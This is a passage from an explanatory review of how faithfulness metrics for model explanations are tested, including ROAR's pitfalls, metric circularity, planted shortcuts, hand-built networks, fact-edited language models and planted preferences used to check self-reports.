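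Zhao and Aletras proposed deleting parts of tokens instead of whole tokens. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. For their soft version of comprehensiveness, they set each number to zero with a probability equal to the token's importance, so a token with importance 0.8 loses about 80% of its numbers. For soft sufficiency, the same token keeps about 80%. They reran Chan and colleagues' test on four datasets with five attribution methods. The soft version raised the diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529, and that of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462.

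Even the improved figures are close to 0.5, far below the roughly 0.75 that Chan and colleagues reported. The datasets, models and attribution methods differed, but the scoring may also contribute to the gap. Zhao and Aletras used versions of the metrics that treat any rise in the answer's probability as no change. This can produce ties, which get no credit in their formula, so part of the improvement could come from fewer ties. The size of the importance scores also determines how much the soft metrics erase, so the comparison is fair only if the real and random scores have similar averages.

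### Retraining the model after deletion

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, tackles the problem of unfamiliar inputs with a procedure called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Blank out the highest-ranked pixels in each image.
3. Train a new model on the damaged training images.
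4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.

The new model has trained on damaged images, so they are familiar to it. If its accuracy is low, the missing pixels must have held useful information, and the attribution method gets a good score. Because training results vary by chance, Hooker and colleagues trained five models for each method and level of deletion. They also tested ROAR on artificial data whose informative features they knew. Accuracy stayed level until the deletions reached these features, at the 75% deletion level.

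ROAR's weakness is that it tests a retrained model, while the attribution explains the original one. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR is therefore more a measure of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose that a model recognises cars by the front wheel alone, and an attribution correctly highlights it. After ROAR deletes the front wheel, the new model can learn to use the back wheel, so accuracy hardly falls and the attribution scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when features are fully redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. ROAR also can't score a single explanation, only a method applied to a whole dataset, and the retraining takes a lot of compute.

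ROAR also rewards blurry attributions. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows this most simply with a test that uses no attribution method. A model retrained on bird photographs with half of each image deleted as randomly scattered pixels had an accuracy of 0.71. When the deleted half was one randomly placed rectangle, accuracy was 0.28. Neither choice uses any information about the model, yet ROAR would rate the rectangle as a far better explanation. Scattered gaps probably do less damage because neighbouring pixels look alike, so most of the picture survives.

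Blurring an attribution has a similar effect, because it gathers the deleted pixels into patches. Song and colleagues blurred nine kinds of map on three datasets at three levels of deletion, and blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of the 81 comparisons. Blurring uses nothing but the map, so it can't add information about the model. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR results level with those of two better-scoring methods.

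Song and colleagues also prove that a ROAR score can improve while an attribution loses all its information about the model. For example, an image might have two pixels, each randomly black or white, with the colour of the first as the correct label. Some models rely on the first pixel and some on the second, and the attribution correctly identifies which. When a model relies on the second pixel, ROAR deletes that pixel, and a model retrained without it can still read the label from the first. An attribution that pointed to the first pixel for every model would get a better ROAR score.

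ROAD, a later variant, changes the removal step to reduce a different problem, which is that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. A bird-shaped hole, for example, suggests a bird. Blurring still improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. In a 2026 version of their paper, Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of each method's maps alongside its ROAR score. Without any added blurring, smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. This correlation isn't conclusive by itself, because smoother methods might also be more faithful. The blurring experiment is stronger evidence because it changes only the smoothness.

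### Metrics that work like the explainers they score

Ju and colleagues raised the objection of circularity in 2022: a metric gives an advantage to explainers that work in the same way as it does. Word Omission, one of the six attribution methods in Chan and colleagues' test, is a clear example. It scores each token *i* by deleting it:

importance of *i* = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *i*)

For a single token, this is also the formula for comprehensiveness. Word Omission therefore gets the highest possible comprehensiveness when the cut-off allows only one token, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

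The importance–probability correlation is even more circular. It correlates the tokens' importance with *p*(*x* without *i*) and reverses the sign. Word Omission's importance scores are a constant minus these same probabilities, so its score on this metric is always 1, the maximum. About one in six of Chan and colleagues' pairs used Word Omission, and the metric could hardly fail on those. Without those pairs, the metric's diagnosticity on BERT falls from 0.67 to about 0.60.

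The advantage doesn't carry over to every deletion metric. In the film-review example above, the fraction-of-tokens metric ranked Word Omission last of four methods, probably because deleting several words together can have a different effect from deleting each one alone. If deleting a word changes the output, that is some evidence that the word mattered. But when the metric and the explainer rely on the same measurement, a high score adds no independent evidence. An explainer could even search directly for the tokens that maximise comprehensiveness.

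### Disagreement and the choice of settings

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and found no agreed standard for evaluating explanations. They sorted the publications' metrics, which cover faithfulness and other qualities, into 41 groups. The choice of faithfulness metric matters because these metrics often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports this for tabular data, and Tomsett and colleagues found it for images.

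Tomsett and colleagues tested four attribution methods and an edge detector on 10,000 small images, using a single model. One of their metrics replaces pixels one at a time and averages the fall in the model's confidence. If a method is faithful, confidence should fall quickly when its most important pixels are replaced first, and slowly when its least important are. But the two orders gave opposite rankings. The attribution method gradient × input ranked first or second when the most important pixels went first, but last when the least important did. The edge detector ranked among the best in that second order, even though it ignores the model. It gives low scores to large plain areas, and replacing these with an average colour removes little that the model uses.

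The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if the rankings agree no more than chance. The highest alpha for any metric was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. Values below 0.65 are often considered unreliable. Some of this variation may be real, since one method could be more faithful on frogs and another on trucks. Either way, an average over thousands of images is a poor guide to which method will do best on a given image.

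Even a single metric can give different winners, depending on its settings. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, scored three attribution methods on images of handwritten digits. They changed only what replaced the deleted pixels, from random noise to a blurred version of the image. Lower scores are better:

| Attribution method | Score with noise | Score with blur |
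|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP went from last place to first when the replacement was switched to blur. Both replacements are common in published research, so someone who wanted LRP to win could choose blur without arousing suspicion.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then deliberately searched for favourable settings. They tried 18 combinations, from three sizes for the group of pixels deleted at each step, three replacements for those pixels, and the choice of whether to rescale the attributions. On a dataset of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. They could change the results less on ImageNet.

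They also greatly improved the scores of individual methods. LRP's score on the digits, for example, fell from 25.20 to 7.86. This is weaker evidence of manipulation than the changes in ranking, because the score appears to be a sum over deletion steps, and larger groups of pixels would lower it by reducing the number of steps. Each ranking compares all three methods under the same settings.

The choice of replacement affects other metrics too. Stassin and colleagues ran six faithfulness metrics with four different replacements, such as black and white, and compared the resulting rankings of attribution methods. For some metrics, the correlation between rankings was below 0.2. The exception was Selectivity, which replaces whole patches of the image. Its correlations stayed above 0.85.

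Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable setting, although researchers still have to decide which settings are reasonable. Averaging can't correct a fault that all the settings share, such as unfamiliar inputs. Across their four datasets, the average ranks on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 were 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for saliency. The largest gap between methods, 0.12, was smaller than any method's standard deviation, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.31.

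## Models built to have a known cause: planted ground truth for attributions

Researchers can separate a metric's failures from those of the attribution methods it scores by building a model in which a chosen feature, such as a made-up word or a watermark, decides the output. Because they know this feature, they can also tell whether a heat map that highlights something unexpected is wrong or the model really relied on the wrong thing. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that with an ordinary heat map, a viewer can't tell which of these happened.

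Most studies of this kind test explainers, the methods that produce explanations, by checking whether they point to the planted feature. Testing a metric also requires checking whether it gives better scores to the explainers that find the feature.

### Shortcuts in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts in film reviews and Wikipedia comments. They sampled texts from each dataset, inserted new tokens such as #0 and #1, and relabelled the texts according to these tokens alone. Adding the altered texts made each dataset 20% larger. They used three rules:

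- **Single token:** #0 means label 0 and #1 means label 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens appear, and the one that comes first gives the label.

They then made two checks on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut. A model trained on the altered data should get nearly everything right, and a model trained on the original data should do no better than chance. The lowest accuracy among the models trained on the altered data was 99.7%, and all the models trained on the original data got 50%.

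Bastings and colleagues took as many of an explainer's top-ranked tokens as the shortcut contains and measured precision, the share of them that were shortcut tokens. The results depended heavily on the model. One simple explainer scores each token by the magnitude of its gradient. On BERT, its precision was at least 0.99 in seven of nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. On an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text in order, it was only about 0.5 in six of the nine. Gradient × input found all the single-token shortcuts on the LSTM, but its precision fell to 0.35 for the token-in-context shortcut in long reviews.

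The two accuracy checks can't show that a model uses every token in a longer shortcut. In the token-in-context test set, every text contains the context token, so a model that ignored it would still score 100%. An attribution that correctly left it out might then get a precision of only 0.5. To discourage models from ignoring the context token, Bastings and colleagues added lone shortcut tokens to some of the original texts without changing their labels. This probably worked, because other explainers found both tokens far more often on the same LSTM, but measuring accuracy on texts with a lone token would be a more direct check.

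Images pose a similar problem. If a watermark appears on every photograph of one bird species, a model may learn the watermark, the bird or both. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this by making the bird uninformative:

1. Keep each image's label with probability *r*, and otherwise swap it for the other species.
2. Add a watermark or other artefact to the images that now have one of the two labels.
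3. Train the model on the result.

A model that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most *r* or 1 − *r*, whichever is larger. With *r* = 0.5, that limit is 50%. On a test set of 200 images, such a model would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁰ of reaching 95%, so a model that reaches it must be using the artefact.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with *r* = 0.5, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. In these models, nearly all of the attribution should fall on the area where the artefact can appear. When that area covered 40% of the image, SHAP, the best explainer, put 69% of the attribution there on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

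That area counts as correct even in images without the artefact, because a model can use its absence as evidence. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier designs for overlooking this and for assuming that a model uses whatever predicts the label. One earlier dataset placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and treated the background as the only correct attribution. A model that Zhou and colleagues trained on it was also highly accurate on the animals alone. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) relies on a weaker ground truth, namely which of two models or inputs should give a feature more importance. Zhou and colleagues object that even this can be wrong, since a model that classifies backgrounds can ignore a foreground object that also predicts the label.

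Random labels solve the problem but make the test less realistic, because real images usually contain some genuine evidence. With a higher *r*, the bird becomes informative again and the correct attribution is less certain. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to show that, for a model with near-perfect accuracy, the artefact's share of the attribution should be at least 1.5 − *r*. If *r* is 0.8, any share from 0.7 to 1 is acceptable, so the test can no longer distinguish between explainers whose shares fall within that range.

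Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly measured how much their models relied on a shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that a model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the model switched to the shortcut's class. Models that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on it. Models that switched less than 10% of the time served as controls to test for false alarms.

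Adebayo and colleagues found false alarms when they compared each attribution with an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut, in this case a small text tag. For dog photographs, the average similarity of simple gradients to this map was 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so someone looking for the tag in these maps would find it either way. The 0.71 may partly reflect how the model works, because a model that switches classes when a tag appears can still use the rest of the image. That can't explain the 0.76, which comes from models that hardly reacted to the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion about some explainers, and proposes a way to compare different types when the user doesn't know what shortcut to look for.

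### Synthetic data with a known rule

Researchers can also generate the whole dataset from a rule. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) made small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Under a simple rule, the label is 1 whenever the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if it isn't.

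There are 12 possible combinations of objects, and Kim and colleagues checked the model's accuracy on new images of each combination that the rule covers. This is stricter than checking overall accuracy, because a model that had learned only half of the rule would fail on particular combinations. It also shows how the output changes when a single object is added or removed.

An explainer succeeded on a combination if more than half of its attribution fell on the objects that mattered. Most explainers met this threshold on average under simple rules, but most fell short under complex ones. Under the complex rules, there was only one case in which an explainer succeeded on every combination with both relevant and irrelevant objects. Integrated gradients, one of the best explainers in the study, highlighted essentially every object in the image, whichever rule the model followed. Replacing the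 black background with photographs of baseball stadiums made the results worse.

A single strong shortcut is therefore an easy test for metrics as well as explainers. If one token decides the output, deleting it removes all the evidence, which is ideal for a metric like comprehensiveness. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed every article in positive beer reviews to "the" and every article in negative ones to "a". The model could infer the label from any one of them, so deleting a few would leave plenty of evidence. A metric that works on single-token shortcuts could easily fail here. Explainers had mixed results on these reviews. The model's attention weights gave articles 8.6% of the total, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Nearly all the rationale models, which select some of the words and then classify the text from those alone, picked out the articles almost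 perfectly.

A perfect score on synthetic data doesn't prove that the model learned the intended rule. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels were meant to depend on objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. The 12 combinations would reveal a model that ignores a whole object, but not one that recognises a box by its corners.

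### Networks that follow a known program

Zhang and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to avoid this uncertainty. Their network identifies which of several colours covers the most pixels in an image. To detect a colour, it checks the red, green and blue values separately, and each check gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative number with 0, so the output is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels.

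This network's design determines the correct attribution for each pixel, including its sign, because every pixel of a given colour adds equally to that colour's score and counts against the others. Zhang and colleagues scored explainers by F1 and set the pass mark at 0.5. Integrated gradients, which compares the image with a blank reference image, passed when the reference had the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when it was black, a common default. DeepSHAP passed when only the location of the attribution counted, but failed when the sign counted too. Researchers therefore still have to decide what an explanation should get right, even when the cause is known.

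*Tracr* (2023) allows a similar approach for transformers. It compiles a readable program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know which internal part performs each step. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues report in *InterpBench* (2024) that most of the weights and activations in these networks are zero. An explainer could therefore do well just by finding the nonzero ones.

*InterpBench* instead provides 86 transformers that learned to follow known programs, nearly all of which Tracr can compile. Training rewards each network for matching its program when values are swapped between inputs. Suppose a program adds *x* and *y*. On the input (2, 3) it gives 5, but if we replace *x* with its value from another input, (5, 1), it gives 8. If we run the network on (2, 3) but copy in the activity of the part assigned to *x* from the second input, the network should also output 8.

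This isn't enough by itself, because parts of the network that don't correspond to anything in the program may still affect the network's answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore also penalised the network if swapping the activity of those parts changed its answer. They trained each of their 16 main models until it passed both kinds of check on all the validation data.

Gupta and colleagues tested explanations called circuits, which are sets of internal parts that supposedly carry out the task, by comparing them with the true circuit. The ACDC method clearly beat one version of Subnetwork Probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004), whereas earlier comparisons without a known circuit had been much less clear. The same networks could be used to test metrics. A common metric for circuits switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the network can still do the task. The entire network would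 get a perfect score if proposed as the circuit, and comparing it with a known circuit would make this fault obvious.

These networks are more realistic than compiled ones. On 11 tasks, Gupta and colleagues removed the parts that ACDC had rejected and measured accuracy. The networks' accuracy tracked that of ordinarily trained networks more closely than compiled networks' accuracy did. But each network performs only one small task, so its features have little need to share internal space the way researchers believe features in large models do. The spare parts are also guaranteed to be inactive only on inputs like those used in training. If a metric creates unfamiliar inputs by deleting tokens, these parts may affect the answer, and the planted truth may no longer hold.

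### From testing explainers to testing metrics

We can turn a test of explainers into a test of a metric by ranking the explainers on how well they recover the planted feature, ranking them again by the metric, and correlating the two rankings. The table below does this for comprehensiveness. The precision figures are Bastings and colleagues' results for one version of each explainer, using BERT on short film reviews with the ordered-pair shortcut. The comprehensiveness scores are invented.

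| Explainer | Precision | Rank | Comprehensiveness (invented) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 1.00 | 1 | 0.62 | 2 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 3 | 0.51 | 3 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 4 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Gradient × input | 0.31 | 5 | 0.35 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between an explainer's two ranks and *n* is the number of explainers. Four explainers are one place out, so Σ*d*² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

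This high correlation could be due to chance. Five explainers can be ranked in 120 ways, and 8 of these give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a metric that ranked them at random would do this well about 7% of the time. LIME's first place is also suspicious because LIME masks tokens, much as comprehensiveness does. Without LIME the correlation is still 0.8, but with only four explainers a random ranking would do this well 17% of the time. A convincing test needs more explainers, and several models and shortcuts.

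The shortcuts also have to be hard enough that the explainers score differently. For the LSTM with the single-token shortcut in the same reviews, gradient × input and versions of LIME and integrated gradients all had a precision of 1.00. When explainers tie, there is no true ranking for the metric to match.

Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built network to test three metrics in this way. Insertion adds pixels in order of importance and tracks the output, while Deletion removes them. Sensitivity-N checks whether the total importance of a group of pixels matches the change in output when they are removed. They also built a second version of the network that behaves unpredictably when the input contains a colour it wasn't designed to handle, to imitate how a trained network may react to unfamiliar inputs. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with the true ranking of the explainers.

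| Metric | Predictable network | Unpredictable on unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three metrics did worse on the unpredictable network, and Insertion's ranking became almost unrelated to the true one. This is direct evidence that unfamiliar inputs can mislead a metric, though the size of the effect depends on how Zhang and colleagues built the network. Unfamiliar inputs can't be the only problem, because Insertion did poorly even on the predictable network. The differences between the metrics are less certain because there were so few explainers to rank.

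Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested metrics differently, by giving them only correct explanations and looking for perfect scores. They trained decision trees to predict a number from the circles, squares and crosses in an image. These trees reach their output through a series of checks on single pixels. The explanation highlights the pixels checked for that image, weighted by a standard measure of how useful each check was in training. The table gives average scores for 2,000 images with a black background and 2,000 with textured backgrounds, where deleting pixels creates stranger inputs.

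| Metric | Perfect score | Black background | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that these metrics are too unreliable for real use. For three of the four metrics, the large differences in scores between backgrounds support this conclusion, because the explanations were equally correct in both cases. The metrics' failure to give perfect scores is weaker evidence. The path shows which pixels the tree used, but the weights are a choice, and different weights would change the scores. Region Perturbation averages how far the output falls as parts of the image are replaced. Outputs in this task lie between about −0.92 and 0.92, so an image with an output of 0 could never score 1, however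 good its explanation.

Pairs of explanations would avoid this difficulty. If the pixels on a decision tree's path stay the same, changing any other pixel can't affect the output. Moving the weights to pixels off the path therefore gives an explanation that is certainly wrong for that image. Researchers could then measure a metric's diagnosticity with almost no risk of mislabelling pairs. Moving only one or two of the weights would make the test harder.

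## Planted causes for language explanations and self-reports

Random numbers can serve as a bad attribution, but almost any metric could reject random words as an explanation. A fair test of metrics for explanations in words therefore needs two fluent explanations of the same output, only one of which gives the real reason. Researchers can produce such pairs by planting the reason in the language model itself.

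### One answer, two reasons

Zaman and Srivastava plant causes by editing facts in a model, in a framework they call Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of the model so that it encodes Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it encodes her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. They then use the metric to score this explanation and the matching one about a lawyer, both on the first copy. The metric passes if it gives the researcher explanation the higher score.

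The two explanations are about equally fluent and equally false, so a metric can't pass by measuring plausibility. Researchers could also test the same pair on the lawyer copy, where the labels are reversed. Any advantage a metric got from merely scoring some wordings higher would then be cancelled out across the two copies.

The framework has four tasks:

- **Fact check:** yes/no questions like the one about Rihanna.
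- **Analogy:** "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___", with Tonga and France as options. One copy has the real capitals, while the other has new capitals for half of the countries. The altered copy can still choose France because Paris is a city there, so an explanation about cities is faithful to it and one about capitals is not.
- **Object counting:** "How many of 'countertop', 'grape' and 'kiwifruit' are fruits?" The answer is 2, and it stays 2 if an edit turns the countertop into a fruit and the grape into furniture.
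- **Multi-hop reasoning:** 200 questions that need several facts. More people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children, and the answer is the same whether an edit gives Khan seven children or eleven.

Zaman and Srivastava used two editing methods. In-context editing (ICE) writes the new fact into the prompt and instructs the model to use it. MEMIT changes the weights in the layers that store the fact. MEMIT needs facts in a rigid form, so they left it out of the multi-hop task. Their main experiments used ICE and explanations written to match the edits, not explanations from the edited models. The table shows diagnosticity scores from an early version of the study, first for Qwen2.5-7B and then for Gemma-2-9B.

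| Metric | Fact check | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Explanation after the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual mention | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| *CoT* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
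| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of its eight tests. No metric scored significantly above 0.5 on the multi-hop task, though with only 200 pairs, a metric has to order about 57% of them correctly for us to rule out chance.

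Simulatability and the counterfactual mention test scored near zero because this version counted ties as failures. The same rule exaggerates how much more diagnostic graded scores are than yes/no ones. On the fact-check task with Qwen, filler tokens scored 0.008 as a yes/no metric and 0.824 as a graded one. If the yes/no metric tied on nearly all the pairs, giving ties half credit would have raised its score to about 0.5.

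### Why the best metric changed

The early version concluded that all the metrics often fail to beat a random baseline. The conference version, from November 2025, uses the same four tasks, but Zaman and Srivastava report in it that filler tokens performed best overall. They had changed two scoring rules. Ties now earn half credit, and the corruption tests now use the signed change in the answer's probability instead of only the size of the change.

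The tie rule alone could explain why simulatability's fact-check score on Qwen went from 0.013 to 0.501. If nothing else affected the score, the metric ranked 13 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and 11 wrongly, and tied on the other 976.

Ties alone can't explain the change in filler tokens, whose fact-check score on Gemma rose from 0.280 to 0.893. Even if every failed pair had been a tie, half credit would only have raised the score to 0.640. Counting the sign of the change in probability probably explains most of the rest. In an invented example, the researcher copy answers "No" with probability 0.95 when dots replace the explanation. The faithful explanation raises this to 0.98, while the unfaithful one, about a lawyer, contradicts the edited fact and lowers it to 0.80. The early version used only the sizes of these changes, 0.03 and 0.15, so it would rate the unfaithful explanation higher.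 With signs, the scores are 0.03 and −0.15, and the faithful explanation comes first.

Signed scores make more sense, because an explanation that makes the model less sure of its answer is unlikely to be the reason for it. But once dots replace the explanations, the answer's probability is nearly the same for both, so subtracting it hardly affects their order. The test then mostly measures which explanation leaves the model more confident. An explanation that agrees with the edited fact will usually do so, whether or not the answer depended on it. A good baseline would be to rank the explanations using only the answer's probability before the replacement.

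ICE makes this shortcut easier because it leaves the edited fact in the prompt, so a metric may only be detecting that one explanation repeats the prompt. MEMIT removes this clue by putting the fact in the weights. In the early version, switching to MEMIT reduced filler tokens' fact-check score on Qwen from 0.824 to 0.459, and none of the five CoT metrics reached 0.5. Filler tokens' score was also close to chance, at 0.475, when Qwen wrote the explanations itself. In the conference version, filler tokens also scored near chance on explanations that the model wrote, and on two of the three tasks with MEMIT.

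Incorrect labels could be part of the reason. If an edit fails, the explanation that matches it may not be faithful. Qwen's own explanations for the analogy and counting tasks often left out the edited fact. Even so, the lead of filler tokens seems to depend on the prompt containing the fact and the explanation being written to match it.

The early version presents the choice of editing method as less important, because the metrics' fact-check scores under ICE and MEMIT had a correlation of 0.91. But the correlation falls to −0.37 without simulatability and the counterfactual mention test, which scored close to zero under both methods.

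Larger models didn't give consistently better results either. On object counting in the early version, the paraphrasing metric's score rose from 0.741 to 0.936 as Qwen grew from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while the filler tokens metric's score fell from 0.330 to 0.084. The two scores add up to roughly 1 at each size. Paraphrasing rates an explanation as more faithful when the probability stays stable, and filler tokens does so when it changes, so both trends would appear if larger models reacted more to any edit of the unfaithful explanation.

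### Did the edits work?

The labels are only right if the edits changed the facts that the model uses. Zaman and Srivastava checked this with perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should usually have lower perplexity under the edited model than the unfaithful one. This was true for nearly all the fact-check pairs. Perplexity alone, used as a faithfulness metric, would therefore have a diagnosticity close to 1 on this task, higher than any metric in the table. So a high fact-check score is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

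On the analogy task, fewer than half the pairs passed the perplexity check, yet CC-SHAP scored 0.939 on Gemma, the highest figure in the table. If half the labels were wrong, a metric that agreed with 93.9% of them would identify the more faithful explanation in only 44% to 56% of pairs.

Failing the check doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because the unfaithful explanation on this task states a famous fact. A model may assign high probability to "The capital of France is Paris" even after being edited to name a different capital. A better test would be to ask the edited model what the capital of France is, and then ask questions whose answers depend on it. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that researchers test knowledge editing this way, but say building such tests for their tasks would have taken substantial effort.

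CC-SHAP's high score could also be due to wording. Every analogy pair contrasts a sentence about capitals with one about cities. If CC-SHAP tends to score one of these sentence types higher on a given model, it will get most pairs right or most wrong. Its scores on this task do vary in this way, from 0.939 on Gemma to 0.318 on Qwen. Testing each pair on both copies would normally reveal such a bias, but here the explanation about cities is faithful to both copies, so the labels can't be reversed.

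### Metrics that these pairs can't test

The counterfactual mention test scored 0.000 throughout the table because the explanations were written before the test inserted its word. They had no reason to mention that word, so both members of a pair got the same score, and the zeros are not evidence about the test's quality. Hint tests would have the same problem, because they also need the model to write its explanation after its input is changed. The framework also can't evaluate metrics that score a whole model or dataset instead of a single explanation.

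The test can be run on CC-SHAP, but under ICE the metric lacks the most important information. Zaman and Srivastava keep the edited fact fixed in the prompt and exclude it from all the metrics' operations. CC-SHAP therefore never measures how much the answer depends on that fact, even though it was planted to be the reason for the answer.

The pairs also cover only one kind of unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava mention an unfaithful explanation that cites the number of albums Rihanna has sold, which could be accurate but irrelevant. But in their pairs, the unfaithful explanation always conflicts with an edited fact. A metric could do well by detecting contradictions and still miss a true statement that played no part in the answer, such as the fact about marsupials in the koala example.

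### Preferences with known weights

Researchers can also plant preferences and ask the model to describe them. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chooses between condos that differ in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Plunkett and colleagues drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained the models on 50 choices per character but never showed them the weights.

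They then had each model make 50 new choices per character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights it was actually using. These learned weights are a better reference than the intended ones, because a model may not learn its preferences perfectly. The correlation between learned and intended weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The stated weights correlated with the learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When they asked the original models, which hadn't learned the preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01. The fine-tuned models' answers therefore reflected more than what most people would want in a condo.

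The real accuracy may be somewhat higher, because 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and noise in that estimate lowers the correlation. If GPT-4o had learned the intended weights exactly, estimation noise alone would explain the 0.84, and the corrected correlation would be 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. This is an upper limit, assuming that the noise is unrelated to the model's reports.

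Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models to report the weights correctly for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had planted. For 100 new characters, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71, and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.40 to 0.70.

These results don't establish that the models inspect their own decision process. Plunkett and colleagues point out that learning the preferences may also have taught the models to describe them. A description that arises this way can still be faithful, but it may become wrong if the process changes and the stored description doesn't.

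Researchers could use the same models to test a faithfulness metric. They could write one explanation of a condo choice using the learned weights and another using a different character's weights, then check which gets the higher score. Changing only one of the five weights would make the test harder. Using weights also lets researchers vary how unfaithful the worse explanation is, which they can't do with edited facts.

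### Concepts injected into activations

Concept injection plants a cause for a single answer, unlike fine-tuning, which plants a lasting one. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added patterns to a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To get the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts", then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

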